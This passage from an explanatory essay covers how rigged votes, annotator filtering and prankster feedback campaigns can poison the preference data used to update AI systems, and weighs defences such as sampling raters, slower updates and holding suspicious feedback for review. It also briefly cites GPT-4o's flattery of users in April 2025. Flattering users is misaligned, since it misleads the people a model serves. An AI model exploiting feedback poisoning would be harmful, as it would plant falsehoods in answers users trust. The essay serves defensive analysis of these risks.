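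Min and colleagues tested a filter on Chatbot Arena that discards votes contradicting a strong past trend. The strictest version discards every vote for the underdog when the favourite is expected to win more than 70% of the time. Rigging still raised the chosen model by six or seven places. If a quarter of honest voters prefer the underdog, the filter also deletes their votes and records the favourite as the unanimous choice.

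Even removing raters for inconsistency can change the result. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered out annotators who often contradicted themselves, and the majority view of whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many inconsistent answers aren't real preferences, so the filtered result may well be better. But with an effect this large, a company's choice of which raters to trust can also determine what counts as harmful.

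A company can reduce this conflict by examining why users gave their ratings as well as counting them. If the ten low ratings all come from students writing in Spanish, staff can read a few of the conversations and see whether the explanations make sense. Bridging also resists one-sided campaigns, although it can overlook groups that don't fit its scale of viewpoints. The company can also invite a random sample of established users to rate answers. Saboteurs can't choose to be in the sample, so the company doesn't have to discard unusual ratings, and it can invite extra Spanish speakers to hear from enough of them. This costs more than collecting clicks, and the invited users can still exaggerate.

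### Slower updates and honest corrections

Updating less often makes a short campaign less powerful. Suppose the homework helper normally receives 500 reactions a day, and pranksters add 1,500 in one afternoon. The pranksters supply 75% of the feedback used in the next update if the company retrains every day, but about 9% if it retrains every 30 days.

Updating less often also delays honest corrections. If the helper teaches a wrong rule for dividing fractions and 40 students a day ask about it, a daily update might fix the problem after 40 wrong answers, while a monthly update could allow 1,200. Hillel and colleagues' results suggest that dilution may do little to stop a determined attacker. The greater benefit of waiting is probably that it gives staff time to notice the pranksters and remove their clicks.

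The company could instead keep updating quickly but hold suspicious feedback for review, such as a sudden burst of clicks or a run of reactions from new accounts. But a burst of complaints may be the first sign of a real fault. Users objected to GPT-4o's flattery all at once in April 2025, and a filter that held back sudden surges could have delayed the discovery of the problem. Someone would have to read the held feedback within hours, which is expensive if attackers can easily fill the queue.

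The company can act faster on factual complaints than on matters of taste because it can check them. Staff can look up the rule for dividing fractions without knowing who reported the mistake or why, and one correct report is enough. To decide whether the helper should give more hints, the company has to count opinions, so it has more reason to wait. Before a release, it could also compare the old and new versions' answers on topics where a few accounts supplied much of the feedback. A planted falsehood is more likely to show up there than in a general benchmark, and a staged release would limit how many students saw one that got through.
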